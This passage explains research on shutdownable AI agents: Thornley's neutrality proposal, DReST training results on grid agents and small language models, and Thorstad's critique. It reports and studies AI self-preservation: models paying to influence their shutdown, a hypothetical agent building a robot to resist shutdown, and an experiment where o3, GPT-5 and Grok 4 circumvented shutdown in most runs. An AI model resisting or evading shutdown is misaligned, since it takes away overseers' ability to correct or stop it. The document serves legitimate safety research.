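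Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what X gives if the history has length i. An expected-utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length. This agent leaves the probabilities out.

An investment example shows how the proof works. Exploiting an opportunity now earns $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, which we write as (1, 1). Investing earns nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, or (0, 3).

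1. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers (0, 3) to the slightly worse (0, 2.8).
2. By the exchange rate and the weak independence condition, it is indifferent to moving utility between lengths. So (0, 2.8) is exactly as good as (1.2, 1.6).
3. Neutrality implies that it prefers (1.2, 1.6) to (1, 1).
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to exploiting.

The next table compares this agent with an expected-utility maximizer in three of Thornley's cases. Each agent picks the option with the higher number in its column.

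| Option | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected utility | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 1% | 2.97 | 3 |
| Work | 1 | 101 | 1% | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 99% | 3 | 104 |

In the first case, the maximizer resists and the neutral agent doesn't. In the second, both invest, so the neutral agent can make long-term plans. Thornley compares the neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save money but wouldn't take precautions against death.

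Such an agent's preferences are incomplete over the full set of lotteries but complete over the ones Thornley expects it to face. An observer who saw only the choices it makes in deployment might find no gaps in its preferences. It can pursue goals as persistently as a maximizer while giving no weight to when it is shut down, so an agent can be goal-directed without resisting shutdown.

### What could go wrong

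The third case in the table shows a drawback of neutrality. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes, and it ignores that theft makes early shutdown almost certain. Thornley accepts that neutral agents are reckless in this way, but replies that they let people shut them down, so developers can retrain them to care about not stealing and then try again.

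Another problem is that neutral agents violate independence. Suppose X gives an 80% chance of early shutdown with $1 and a 20% chance of late shutdown with $6. Y gives a 20% chance of early shutdown with $1 and an 80% chance of late shutdown with $5. The agent prefers X, because early shutdown pays the same in both and late shutdown pays more in X. Now mix each with an even chance of Z, which always gives late shutdown with $1. Early shutdown still pays $1 in both mixtures, but late shutdown now averages $1.83 in the mixture with X and $2.78 in the mixture with Y. The average falls less with Y because Y's $5 is more likely than X's $6, so Z's $1 has less weight. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y.

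This can give the agent a reason to make commitments in advance. In one of Thornley's cases, a coin toss will decide the agent's prospects, and before the toss the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well. The agent builds the robot if it is free, by 5.33 to 4.5, but not if it costs $1. Thornley argues that such commitments will usually be expensive and that the cheapest ones will usually be easy for people to spot. He makes the same reply to the worry that money pumps for independence would lead neutral agents to change their preferences. But in the robot example, the agent builds the robot whenever it costs less than about 42 cents, and a software agent might be able to set up something similar with a few lines of code.

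A neutral agent might also resist shutdown because it reasons that, if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful and can expect to achieve a lot. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail. An agent could also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the shutdown button. To guard against this, Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

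### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents with a reward designed for this purpose, called DReST. The agents move around a small grid, collect coins, and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. DReST gives less reward for coins when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. To do well, the agent must vary the length while still collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has.

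The researchers measure these two abilities separately:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected at length l / most coins possible at length l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l, and coins are averages. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness grades the agent separately at each length, so unlike MEG it doesn't count random choice across a gap as a mistake.

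*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks tested on unfamiliar grids, and to language models. On the test grids, agents trained with DReST had 11% higher Usefulness than conventionally trained agents under one learning algorithm and 18% higher under another.

The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached nearly the maximum on both measures. The researchers then gave them a new kind of problem, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurs. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

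| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

Another version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests DReST on four language models and compares them with models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. DReST lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where there was little to gain from influencing shutdown.

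The training carried over to a situation it hadn't covered. But Qwen still gave paying an average probability of 0.30, while a neutral agent would never pay. These are also small models answering questions about shutdown, so we can't infer from the results what a much more capable agent would do if it could really prevent its own shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the method makes agents perform worse. Suppose the best short game yields one coin and the best long game yields two. A conventional agent always chooses the long game and collects two coins, while a neutral agent chooses between the two at random and averages 1.5. Both score 1 for Usefulness. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be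 richer if you didn't pay. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley considers a similar comparison and replies that the reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers staying out of jail. A neutral agent has no preference between a short history and a long one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the user still gets fewer coins. In real use the agent would always face same-length lotteries, so it wouldn't choose lengths at random. It would still give up results that depend on staying switched on.

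Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on how much AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned 13 models partway through a list of maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad therefore doubts that shutting systems down will be difficult. But instructions help only if the system follows them, and Thornley designed his proposal for agents whose other goals developers have failed to get right.
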